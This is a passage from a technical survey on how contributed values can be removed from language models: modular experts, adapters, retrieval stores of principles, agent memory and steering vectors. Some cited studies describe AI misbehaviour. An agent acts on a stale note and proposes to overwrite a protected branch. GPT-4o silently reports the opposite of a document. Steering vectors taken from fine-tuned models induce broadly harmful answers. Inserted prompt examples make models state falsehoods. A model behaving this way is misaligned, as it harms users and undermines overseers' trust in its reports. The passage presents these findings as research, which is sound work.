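| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.3 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 52.4 | 47.8 |
| Joint training on the same data | not tested | 51.5 |
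| Joint training with the same compute, half the data | not tested | 46.3 |

A single mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data as FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points higher, but used about twice as much compute. With equal compute, it scored 1.5 points lower. Training the modules separately therefore lowers performance if data is scarce, but perhaps not if compute is scarce.

The router tuning in the table is optional, and it weakens the guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private data. After combining all the experts, the developer uses these documents to adjust every router row at once, including the public one. The news expert is present during this step, so it affects the adjustments to the other rows, and deleting the expert and its own row afterwards doesn't reverse those adjustments. Some of the tuning documents were also chosen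 because they resemble the news owner's data.

For a strict removal, the deployer has to either skip router tuning and accept an average of 51.3 instead of 52.4, or repeat the tuning without the departing owner's documents and expert each time an owner withdraws. Shi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their method. The tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what one expert needed, so repeating it may be practical if withdrawals are rare.

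Another drawback of FlexOlmo is its size, since each expert adds more than 4 billion weights. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reduced this by replacing six of the experts with adapters. Each adapter is a low-rank approximation of the difference between an owner's expert and the public expert. With the best choice of ranks, the model shrank from 33.27 to 10.75 billion weights, and its average score on 120 tasks rose from 45.46 to 47.18. Reasoning tasks generally needed higher ranks than tasks that mostly required knowledge.

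A deployer can remove one of these adapters as easily as a full expert. But the researchers made them from experts that Ai2 had published, and Ai2 had no part in the project, according to its *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). If a real company had owned the news collection and later withdrawn it, Ai2 could have deleted its own copy of the expert, but the adapter computed from that expert would still exist in Denmark.

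The frozen base model also becomes outdated. Every expert depends on that exact model, so a developer that wants to replace it has to ask all the owners to retrain their experts, and some may no longer have their data or want to take part.

### From knowledge to values

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text, which mainly teaches knowledge. Developers usually add values later, when they train the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to extend the approach to this later training and found that freezing everything outside the experts no longer worked. With the shared parts frozen, an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task, barely above the 19.6 of a model without such training. It scored 46.4 when training could also change the layers that convert tokens to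 numbers and back. The researchers suggest that experts can store knowledge well enough, but that changing behaviour also requires changes elsewhere, such as in the attention parts.

Their system, BAR, therefore lets each expert change its own copy of some shared layers. It then averages the copies, combines the experts and trains a new router. One of its four new experts is for safety, trained on examples of when to refuse and when not to. If a deployer deleted only that expert and its router row, a quarter of the change safety training made to the shared layers would remain, because the average weights the four copies equally.

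The deployer can avoid this if it has kept all four copies. It can average the other three, recombine the remaining experts and train a new router without the safety data. Training the router takes little compute, since 5% of the fine-tuning examples were enough. Morrison and colleagues built such a model while adding experts one at a time to reach the full system.

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
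| Initial model | 51.3 |
| With maths, code and tool-use experts | 74.9 |
| With the safety expert as well | 94.0 |

Withdrawing the safety expert would therefore leave a model that scores 74.9 for safety, well above the initial 51.3. Much of that safety seems to come from general examples that the researchers mixed into every expert's training to preserve its other abilities. A maths expert trained on maths alone scored 43.2 for safety, while one also trained on the general examples scored 72.7. If those examples include a contributor's principle, the deployer would have to retrain every expert to remove it.

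Conversely, a module for knowledge can change a model's values. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on maths, medicine and law, and found that the models' values shifted unintentionally. A hospital that supplies only medical knowledge may therefore also contribute values, and remove them if it withdraws.

VISA is a detachable module built for values. A frozen base model writes an answer, and a second model with 4 billion weights rewrites it to fit a target. The target is ten numbers, one for each basic value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition or security. In tests, the rewriter preserved the meaning of the original answers better than the commercial models did, scoring 0.87 for consistency against 0.84 for the best of them. Training improved its match to the target values only modestly, from 0.67 to 0.71. One commercial model matched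 them better, at 0.76, but changed the meaning more.

Switching off the rewriter restores the base model's answers. But a single rewriter was trained on about 45,000 examples covering all ten values, so the deployer can't withdraw one person's examples without retraining it. A user who supplied only a target can withdraw it easily, because the target is just an input.

Having several adapters doesn't solve this if they learn together. In *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several small adapters to make a frozen model more truthful, less biased and safer. Each training example changed only the adapter that already handled it best. Ana's examples could therefore affect which adapter learned from Ben's, so no adapter belongs to either person. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) describes a model with a similar limitation, whose experts develop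 their specialities while training jointly on all the data.

A deployer could instead meet all four conditions by giving each contributor of values a separate adapter. This would suit the medical association's refusals, because a selector like AdapterSwap's could load their adapter when a question looks medical. A principle about candour is harder to accommodate, because it should apply to questions about tax, grief and football even when they don't resemble the examples its contributor supplied. A selector that chooses adapters by subject would often leave it out.

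The deployer could keep the candour adapter loaded all the time and add others when needed, but then the adapters would have to work in combinations that nobody trained. In the single-weight example, Ana's separate adapter adds 5 and Ben's adds 2. Together they move the weight to 7, although Ben wanted 4 and training on both in sequence gave 4.5 or 6. Real adapters can combine much worse. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two most likely adapters instead of loading only the most likely one, Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588.

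## Values kept as text in prompts, memories and retrieval stores

A deployer can also store a contribution as text without training the model on it, which leaves the weights unchanged. Principles from several people can be combined in one input, whereas separately trained adapters may work badly together. To revoke a principle, the deployer deletes the text and everything the system has derived from it. It is easy to make mistakes when deleting the derived material.

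The simplest place to put a principle is the system prompt. This suits a principle such as candour, because the model reads the prompt whatever the subject. *MAC* (2026) points out that people can also inspect and edit the rules in a prompt without retraining the model. A deployer with many thousands of principles can't sensibly put them all in every prompt, so it keeps them in a retrieval store and searches for the few that fit each question.

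### One principle before and after its deletion

Suppose Ana contributes the principle "Point out a serious flaw in someone's plan, even if they haven't asked." The system first turns it into a list of numbers, as AdapterSwap does with queries, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It saves this list, called an embedding, in an index built for fast searching. When a user asks something, the system embeds the question too and compares it with the stored texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

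similarity = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides that sum by the lists' lengths. The system copies the *k* highest-scoring texts into the model's input.

Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A user writes that she needs a resignation letter because she is leaving her job on Friday to open a bakery, and that the bank will decide on her loan next month. Suppose her message has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the system inserts two principles.

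| Principle | Embedding | Similarity | In the input before Ana withdraws? | Afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: Point out a serious flaw in someone's plan | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| Ben: Respect people's decisions about their own lives | (0, 1) | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Carla: Suggest expert advice before a big financial step | (1, 0) | 0.60 | No | Yes |

Before the withdrawal, the model writes the letter and warns the user that she may lose her salary and not get the loan. Afterwards, Carla's principle takes the free place, and the model writes the letter and suggests that the user talk to an adviser. It may still mention the loan, because many models would without any instruction. But the input is now identical to what the system would have built if Ana had never contributed, so the deletion is exact.

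### Finding the right rule

Ana's principle shares almost no words with a message about a bakery, so an ordinary search could easily miss it. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) worked on this problem in *IREA*. An earlier paper, *Align on the Fly* (2023), used legal and moral rules as an external memory for a language model and described itself as the first study to do so.

In IREA, a language model rewrites every rule in the store and each user's story as a situation and a behaviour. For example, a long story about avoiding a friend becomes a situation (a friend keeps treating you with disrespect) and a behaviour (you stop getting in touch). A rule about distancing yourself from disrespectful friends takes the same form, so the two embeddings are close together.

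Han and colleagues tested the system on 1,466 moral dilemmas from the Scruples dataset and 1,818 stories about manners in different cultures from the NormAd dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| What the model read | Qwen, Scruples | Qwen, NormAd | GPT-4o-mini, Scruples | GPT-4o-mini, NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
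| The story alone | 57.8 | 78.8 | 70.7 | 80.1 |
| The story and the top search result | 67.9 | 92.9 | 71.8 | 95.3 |
| The story and the rule that belongs to it | 79.0 | 95.3 | 86.2 | 97.9 |

The search put the matching rule first for only 35% of the Scruples stories and 30% of the NormAd stories. If Qwen matched its bottom-row score whenever it got the matching rule, it must have judged about 92% of the remaining NormAd stories correctly with a different rule. Many NormAd rules can evidently replace one another, so deleting one would often change nothing. For Scruples the same calculation gives 62%, not far above the score without any rule, so a deletion there would matter more. Scruples probably exaggerates how much a good rule helps, because a model wrote each rule specifically for its story, and a contributor's general principle would rarely fit so well.

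A badly matched rule can make a model's answers worse. When the store held 2,000 rules drawn from a separate set of stories, giving GPT-4o-mini the top search result lowered its score on Scruples from 70.7 to 66.4. Deleting a rule can therefore improve a model's answers if the search often picks it for the wrong questions.

Contributors can also supply particular cases with a verdict on each. *Case Repositories* (2023), an OpenAI-funded project, proposed that experts and the public build collections of such cases to guide AI systems. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided on refunds, warranties and claims under written rules. When a request was a close call, the verdicts recorded in similar cases shifted the decision towards the same verdict. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shift was tens of percentage points when the cases were close variants of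 the request. The facts of the cases shifted the decision the other way. A deployer should therefore delete the whole case when its contributor withdraws, because deleting only the verdict would leave facts that could shift later decisions away from what the contributor wanted.

### SILO and the Harry Potter test

*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes an early experiment with deleting copyrighted text from a store. Min, Gururangan and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text in the public domain or under a permissive software licence. They put restricted text, such as recent books, news and private emails, in a store that the model retrieves from only when it runs. Owners who opt out can have their text removed from the store without retraining the model.

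The researchers tried two ways of using the store. One copies a passage into the input, as in the bakery example. The other works on one token at a time. For every token in the store, the system saves a numerical summary of the text that came before it. As the model writes, the system looks for the saved summaries closest to the current text and lets the tokens that followed them vote on what comes next. It then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

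P(next token) = *λ* × P(model) + (1 − *λ*) × P(store)

With *λ* at 0.5, a word with a probability of 2% in the model and 60% in the store has a combined probability of 31%. If deleting entries reduces the store's probability for that word to zero, the combined probability falls to 1%.

On eight kinds of text, mostly unlike the training data, voting closed 91% and copying passages closed 27% of the perplexity gap between SILO's model and Pythia, a model of similar size trained mainly on restricted text.

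To test an opt-out, Min and colleagues measured how well the system predicted each of the seven Harry Potter novels. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six novels in the store, 16.5 with no Harry Potter novels in the store, and 17.4 with no store at all. The difference between the last two figures comes from other authors' books, which were still in the store, not from any trace of the deleted novels.

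In SILO, deleted text is guaranteed not to contribute to any later prediction, because restricted text was kept out of the training data from the start. As with replay and adapters, the guarantee doesn't cover what the base model learned from other people's writing.

### What to delete besides the text

A working system makes many copies of a principle, some of which no longer look like it.

| What to delete | What can happen if it stays |
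|---|---|
| Rewritten versions, such as IREA's situations and behaviours | The principle survives in other words |
| The embedding | Somebody may be able to reconstruct much of a short text from it |
| The index entry | The search finds the principle again, or finds an empty entry that takes up one of the *k* places |
| Cached answers | A user who repeats an old question gets the old answer |
| Summaries | The principle reaches the model mixed with other people's |
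| Open conversations and agents' memories | The model rereads the principle, or answers that followed it |
| Backups | Restoring one brings back everything above |

Han and colleagues generate the rewritten rules in advance and index them, so a deployer that deleted only the originals would leave the searchable versions in place. Rewriting can also add material that the rule's author had not mentioned. For example, the model added examples about moving to a new city and changing jobs to a rule about consulting your partner on major decisions. A search for the original wording might miss some of the derived texts, so the deployer should give each contribution an identifier and attach it to every text derived from it.

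If the system has condensed ten people's principles into one paragraph and one person withdraws, the deployer has to rewrite the summary from the other nine people's principles rather than just delete a sentence, because the withdrawn principles may have affected the wording of the rest. Many keyword searches give more weight to words that few documents contain, so each document slightly affects the scores of all the others. After a deletion, the deployer must recount how many documents contain each word.

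Backups are awkward to edit, so a deployer can instead keep a list of the identifiers of withdrawn entries and delete those entries again whenever it restores an old copy. Until the backup expires, though, the deployer can't truthfully say that it no longer has the text.

### When the store was the only path

Completely deleting a principle from the store gives a strong guarantee that it will not affect future answers, provided it could reach the model only through the store, because it never changed the weights. The deployer can also produce the reference answer to any question by leaving the principle out of the input, which requires one extra run of the model instead of a new training run.

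However, a principle can affect the rest of the store. In *MAC*, several AI agents look at a model's mistakes and then add, edit or remove rules one at a time. If the agents reworded Ben's rule while Ana's was in the list, they may have left out something hers already covered. Deleting hers would then leave a gap in his that would not exist if hers had never been added. IREA's instructions for rewriting rules include three examples. If Ana's principle was one of them, it could have changed the wording of every other rule.

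Deleting a principle from the prompt no longer reliably removes its influence once the deployer trains on its logs. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles in its prompt and revises it. The method requires no training, but it produces pairs of worse and better answers, and the paper shows that developers can fine-tune a model on these pairs. A deployer that does so moves the principle into shared weights, which deleting the text does not change.

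### What an agent loses

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and many agents keep notes from one task to the next. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of these notes is wrong. In their main example, an agent has a note that a shared branch of a software project is unprotected. The project's policy has since changed, but the agent relies on the note and proposes to overwrite the branch's history.

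The researchers gave a coding agent 150 tasks, of which 125 required it to act and 25 required it to stop. They changed only the relevant note.

| State of the note | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the incorrect note prevented most of the unsafe actions. But it recovered less than 7 of the 42 percentage points lost to the note, because the agent now lacked information it needed. In a separate test with sequences of four tasks, an agent without any memory completed none of them correctly.

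StateWise is a system that repairs an agent's notes. Before the agent acts, StateWise removes or changes one note at a time and checks whether the agent's plan changes. It then compares the notes that affected the plan with the actual state of the project, or asks the developer, and saves the correction. The agent with repaired notes did better than one that had a correct note from the beginning, so part of the gain must come from the extra checks and questions.

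These notes are facts about software, and the researchers chose tasks that depended on them. An agent that loses a principle about candour can fall back on what it learned in training, which may be good enough. A clinic's rule about which requests need a nurse's approval is closer to the notes in the experiment, since an agent without it would have to guess. The deployer can't replace a withdrawn rule by looking up a fact, so somebody with the authority to set a new one has to supply it. StateWise also keeps the original note as a record of what it corrected. This helps with finding faults, but after a withdrawal the deployer would have to delete that record too.

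### A contributor who cannot see the prompt

People outside the company usually see a model's answers but not the whole input. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tested whether someone in that position could detect inserted text. They placed examples before a question to make three models state false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the altered answers from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 83% and 86%.

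The classifier does impressively with so little information, but not well enough to check a deletion. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it caught 86% of the altered answers and wrongly flagged about 21% of the normal ones (calculated from the published scores). A contributor who tested 100 answers after a complete deletion would therefore get about 21 false alarms. The inserted examples were also long, extending the average input from 8 tokens to 877, so a single sentence about candour would presumably be harder to detect.

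Youssef and colleagues also tried to cancel the inserted text while leaving it in place. They trained tokens that correspond to no real word to make a model ignore whatever came before them. The tokens raised the rate at which models gave their original answers from at most 2.2% to an average of 67% for the smallest model and 81% and 84% for the other two. They also changed 9% to 15% of the answers to questions with no inserted text. Real words worked less well, and almost never worked on Llama.

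A contributor needs access to the model's internals to use this method, and a deployer with that access can delete the text instead. The tokens may help when the text comes from somewhere the deployer doesn't control. They suppress the text's effect, often imperfectly, so they can at best meet the test standard.

### Whether models follow the text

Principles stored as text are easy to delete, but models may also ignore them easily. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) states that models often struggle to follow a principle given only in the prompt. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) tested whether 13 models could adopt the norms of contrasting Reddit communities through either examples in the prompt or fine-tuning. Larger models did better, but substantial gaps remained, especially on ideologically sensitive subjects. Because the benchmark covers both methods, its results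 are only partial evidence against relying on prompts.

A model's training sometimes overrides the text it is given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o was told to report only what a document stated but reported the opposite without indicating the change, and attributes this to alignment training. If a contributor's principle conflicts with that training, including it in every prompt might have little effect.

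In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared putting a summary of Claude's constitution in a small model's system prompt with training adapters on documents that illustrated the constitution. On a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, the adapters produced large improvements and the prompt had no significant effect. The prompt did help in a simulated office where the model could leak embarrassing information. In other tests, the effect of a safety prompt faded as more text came between it and the user's request. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may follow a prompt more reliably.

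One reply is to train models to follow whatever principles they receive. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models with 7 to 32 billion weights to draft an answer, criticise it against the principles in the prompt and revise it. Each training question came with a random selection from a pool of 125 principles, so memorising a fixed list would not have helped. In tests on 16 new principles, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with versions without this training, which had the same principles in their prompts.

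The trained models also won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons against untrained versions given longer instructions that led them through the same steps. In all five models, serious violations of the new principles were rarer than with a plain prompt. The advantage was smaller in finance, where one model won only 51.5% of comparisons against the plain prompt. The judge may have slightly overrated the trained models. When Bell and colleagues also asked people to compare answers, the majority preferred the trained model in 85.3% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 91.3%. The method uses about six times as many output tokens as a plain prompt.

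The judge also preferred the new method to ordinary Constitutional AI training in about 77% of comparisons on the same base model. This doesn't directly answer the objection, because the test principles were new to both models. The result therefore doesn't show that a principle in the prompt works better than the same principle trained into the weights.

The approach makes revocation easier because it trains a general skill into the weights and leaves each new principle in the prompt, where the deployer can delete it. The people who supplied the 125 training principles can't withdraw them this way. The method also has no way to mark one principle as more important than another. When Ana's candour conflicts with Ben's respect for people's decisions, the model balances them by reasoning about both texts, so deleting Ana's principle can also change how the model applies Ben's.

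## Values added as steering vectors while the model runs

A steering vector changes the model's activations directly, whereas a principle in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The deployer can withdraw a vector by no longer adding it. Withdrawal is harder if the deployer has tuned other people's vectors to work alongside it, or has trained the model while the vector was attached.

### From contrasting examples to a vector

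A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. Each layer reads the activation for every token, adds something to it and passes the result on. The usual recipe for a steering vector, contrastive activation addition (CAA), compares the activations for texts that show a value with those for texts that don't. Suppose contributors write *N* pairs of replies, each with a candid and an evasive answer to the same question. The deployer runs the model on all the replies and records the activation at one layer, *h*⁺ for a candid reply and *h*⁻ for an evasive one. The vector is the average difference:

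*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

While the model answers users, the deployer adds *αv* to each activation *h* at that layer. Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example.

| | Candid reply | Evasive reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's pair | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Ben's pair | (2, 4) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |

The average difference is (2, 2). If a user's question produces the activation (1, 3) and *α* is 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 4), which the later layers take as input.

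Because *v* is an average, the deployer can remove one pair from it exactly, which is simpler than removing a pair's effect from a fine-tuned model. If a pair's difference is *d*, the vector without it is (*Nv* − *d*)/(*N* − 1). When Ana withdraws, this gives 2 × (2, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 3), which is Ben's difference alone.

The deployer has to find a good layer by trial. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Steering worked best about a third to half of the way through three of them, and about two thirds of the way through the fourth, a Qwen model. Raj also computed separate vectors for each model, since activations in one model don't correspond to those in another. A deployer that replaces its model therefore needs the original examples to compute a new vector, so it can't promise contributors both that their values will carry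 over to the new model and that it will delete what they wrote early.

### ConVA

A CAA vector can capture more than the intended value if the two sets of texts also differ in other ways. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express the value of security. The first set often mentioned digital and financial matters, but the second rarely did. The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A vector made from these texts would partly steer the model towards talking about computers.

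Their method, ConVA, has GPT-4o write a counterpart to each text with the same situation and sentence structure but the opposite value. This raised the number of shared words to 17. The researchers then train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart from their activations. For an activation *e*, it estimates the probability that the value is present as

P(value) = sigmoid(*w* · *e* + *b*)

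The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The value vector *v* is *w* scaled to length 1, and it points in the direction in which this probability rises fastest.

ConVA adds just enough of *v* to raise the probability to a chosen threshold, and adds nothing to activations already above it. Suppose that *w* has length 2, that *w* · *e* + *b* is −1 for the current activation (a probability of 27%), and that the threshold is 90%, which corresponds to *w* · *e* + *b* = 2.2. The amount added is then (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. The method does this at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering tends to spoil the wording.

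A separate model acts as a gate and switches the steering on only if the user's question concerns values. In a test on four academic subjects, the original Llama model scored 47.6%, the steered model with the gate scored 45.5%, and the steered model without the gate scored 27.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question had four options.

Jin and colleagues made vectors for the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, which VISA also uses. Three people judged that the intended value came first in 79% to 87% of ConVA's answers, 47% to 52% of CAA's, and 30% to 43% of answers from a model told to play someone with that value. In a further test, ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violated the value.

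To remove a value, the deployer deletes its vector, classifier and examples. The gate can stay, because it is a ready-made detector that was not trained on the contributor's data. If only one of several contributors withdraws, averaging no longer helps, and the deployer has to retrain the classifier. Retraining takes little work, since 100 pairs were enough for one value.

### Vectors for individual people

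In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) tried to steer a model towards individual users' preferences. He used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rated and chose between chatbot answers. He first made one vector for all users from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. He then made a vector for each of four kinds of offensive language (toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats) and combined them for each user, with weights based on the answers that user had disliked.

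He tested the vectors by checking whether steering raised the probability of the user's preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Vector | Successes among 197 records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, weighted by dislikes | 118 | 59.9% |
| Personal, from a model of everyone's choices | 109 | 55.3% |
| The same for everybody | 107 | 54.3% |

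The standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. The best result is therefore probably better than chance, though Diaconescu picked the steering strength that gave the highest score, which biases that result upward. The 11-record gap between the best personal vector and the common one is within sampling error, so the thesis doesn't show that personal steering adds anything.

The system stores only four weights about each user, which the deployer can delete without affecting anyone else. But if some of the answer pairs used to compute the four shared vectors came from that user, the deployer also needs to recompute those vectors. The version based on everyone's choices fitted a single statistical model to 26,762 choices, so each user's choices also slightly influenced other users' weights.

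### What removal restores

Once the deployer sets *α* to zero, the model processes a given text as if the vector had never existed, with no weights to restore or rounding errors to undo. The removal is exact if the deployer trained nothing while the vector was attached and chose no other setting because of it.

To save time, a model stores numbers it has computed for earlier tokens, called keys and values, and reuses them for each new token. Diaconescu points out that a steered model stores keys and values that the vector has already affected. If the deployer stops steering halfway through an answer, the rest of the answer still depends on those affected keys and values. To remove this effect, the deployer has to discard them and compute them again from the text, but any words written under steering remain in the conversation.

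Within a single run, a steering vector's effect may persist after the vector is removed. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In the example above, steering changed (1, 3) to (2, 4). Suppose the next few layers add (0.5, 0.2) to this, whereas they would have added (0.4, 0.2) to the unsteered activation. Subtracting (1, 1) then gives (1.5, 3.2), compared with (1.4, 3.2) without steering. The remaining difference of 0.1 comes from how the layers in between responded to the vector. If it is enough to keep the behaviour going, the effect has become self-sustaining.

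The vectors in this experiment represented word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish or putting verbs in the past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task and the vector had to supply it. The researchers made eight vectors for each of two models, a Qwen and a Llama, and kept the seven for each that clearly worked.

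In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived subtraction was between 22 and 24 of 28 in Qwen, and between 18 and 25 of 32 in Llama. The behaviour therefore depended on the vector still being present through most of the network. The effect's survival after late subtraction is hard to interpret, because unrelated vectors of the same size could also affect the answer by that depth.

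Another of their results supports this. The vectors that worked in their main test were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change in activation when the model saw correct examples of the task. When scaled down to the length of that change, they had less than 2% of the reference effect. Steering seems to have overpowered the later layers without putting the model in its usual state for the task. This is reassuring for a contributor who wants to withdraw, because nothing suggests that the model quickly absorbs the vector's content. Nobody has run the same test on vectors for values, which might behave differently.

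### Side effects while the vector is attached

A steering vector changes more than the behaviour it is meant to change, and withdrawing it reverses all of those changes at once. A deployer therefore needs to know what the vector was changing to predict the effects of withdrawing it.

Raj measured how much steering reduced the models' general ability. For each of seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, he looked for the steering strength that had the most effect while keeping the drop in performance on each of three standard tests within a limit. He did this in both directions on four models, for a total of 56 cases, and then checked the chosen strengths on new questions.

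| Loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

The intended effect usually carried over to new questions, and most failures under the strictest limit came from lost ability. Scores also fell on tests that had not been used to set the limit. With a limit of 3 points, accuracy on school maths fell by about 10 points on average, though the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

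Raj had chosen the strengths with multiple-choice questions, and some of the effects didn't appear in free writing. Steering towards flattery made answers more flattering, and steering away made them less so. But steering in either direction on refusal lowered the average score, from 2.62 out of 4 to 2.25 when steering away from refusal and to 2.51 when steering towards it. If the medical association supplied its refusals as a vector, a multiple-choice test could show the vector working while users saw no more refusals than before.

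In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of all pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average. A single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

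Many side effects between two values occurred in only one direction or changed sign when the direction was reversed. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict these differences, because similarity is the same in both directions. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

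The researchers' own forecast requires no steering. They use ordinary text to learn a table *W*, which estimates how a change at the steering layer will look a few layers later, and a detector *r* for each behaviour. The predicted effect of vector *v* on a behaviour is the overlap between *Wv* and *r*. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast direction was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Before withdrawing a vector, a deployer could use the forecast to choose which other behaviours to test. For example, removing a thoroughness vector may also stop the model from warning users about its doubts.

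Adding a vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used a Hessian, as Sweeney did for weights, to find directions in which a tiny change to the vector strongly alters the model's response. These directions typically accounted for only 1% to 5% of a CAA vector's squared length. For example, the second number in the vector (5, 1) accounts for 1/26 of the squared length, or about 4%.

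Used alone, that small part pushed the model the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs in each of the 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The low end is barely more than half. The more convincing evidence is that removing this part from the full vector improved free writing in all 25 conditions tested. A deployer that cleans a contributor's vector this way creates a second version, and must delete both if the contributor withdraws.

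The most alarming side effect appeared with vectors taken from fine-tuned models. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to write insecure code. They ran both models on the same prompts and added the average difference in their activations to the original model. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tried, most of them unrelated to code, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors made from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had similar effects.

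This doesn't show that a vector made from Ana's pairs of replies would do the same. The data here was harmful to begin with, and the vectors captured everything that fine-tuning had changed, with no matched counterpart to cancel out what was irrelevant. But it is a good reason to check vectors extracted from a fine-tuned model, because the narrow subject of the training data is a poor guide to how widely the vector acts.

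### Two contributors' vectors

With vectors from Ana and Ben at the same layer, the activation becomes

*h* + *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂

If Ana withdraws, removing her term leaves exactly *h* + *α*₂*v*₂. This matches the retraining reference only if the deployer would have chosen the same *α*₂ without her, which it often would not have.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with adding steering vectors together. Longer vectors outweigh shorter ones, and in one model's early layers some traits had vectors 2.8 times as long as others. Vectors that point in opposing directions partly cancel, as happened with those for concise and expert answers (cosine similarity −0.45). Similar vectors amplify each other, as happened with those for casual and empathetic answers (0.46). Deployers therefore have to tune the strengths for each combination.

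Suppose Ana's and Ben's vectors each have length 1, their cosine similarity is *c*, and the deployer gives both the same strength *α*. The total push along Ben's direction is then *α*(1 + *c*). To make this equal to 1, the deployer sets *α* to 1/(1 + *c*).

| Similarity of the vectors | Strength tuned for both | Push along Ben's direction with both | Push after removing Ana's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
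| −0.45 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.46 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 |

Removing Ana's vector leaves Ben's too weak if the two are similar and far too strong if they oppose each other, perhaps strong enough to spoil the writing. In Diaconescu's tests, raising the common vector's strength from 1.5 to 2 increased perplexity from 41 to more than 48,000. Either way, Ben's old strength setting is a residual effect of Ana's contribution, and the deployer has to tune it again as if she had never taken part. This calculation assumes that the vectors' effects add up. None of these studies removed one of two vectors and measured what happened to the other.

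Perpendicular vectors mostly avoid the problem. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the language of the answer with one for brevity. Both took effect when the researchers added each at the layer where it worked best and the two were nearly perpendicular. The combination became less reliable as the vectors became more similar.

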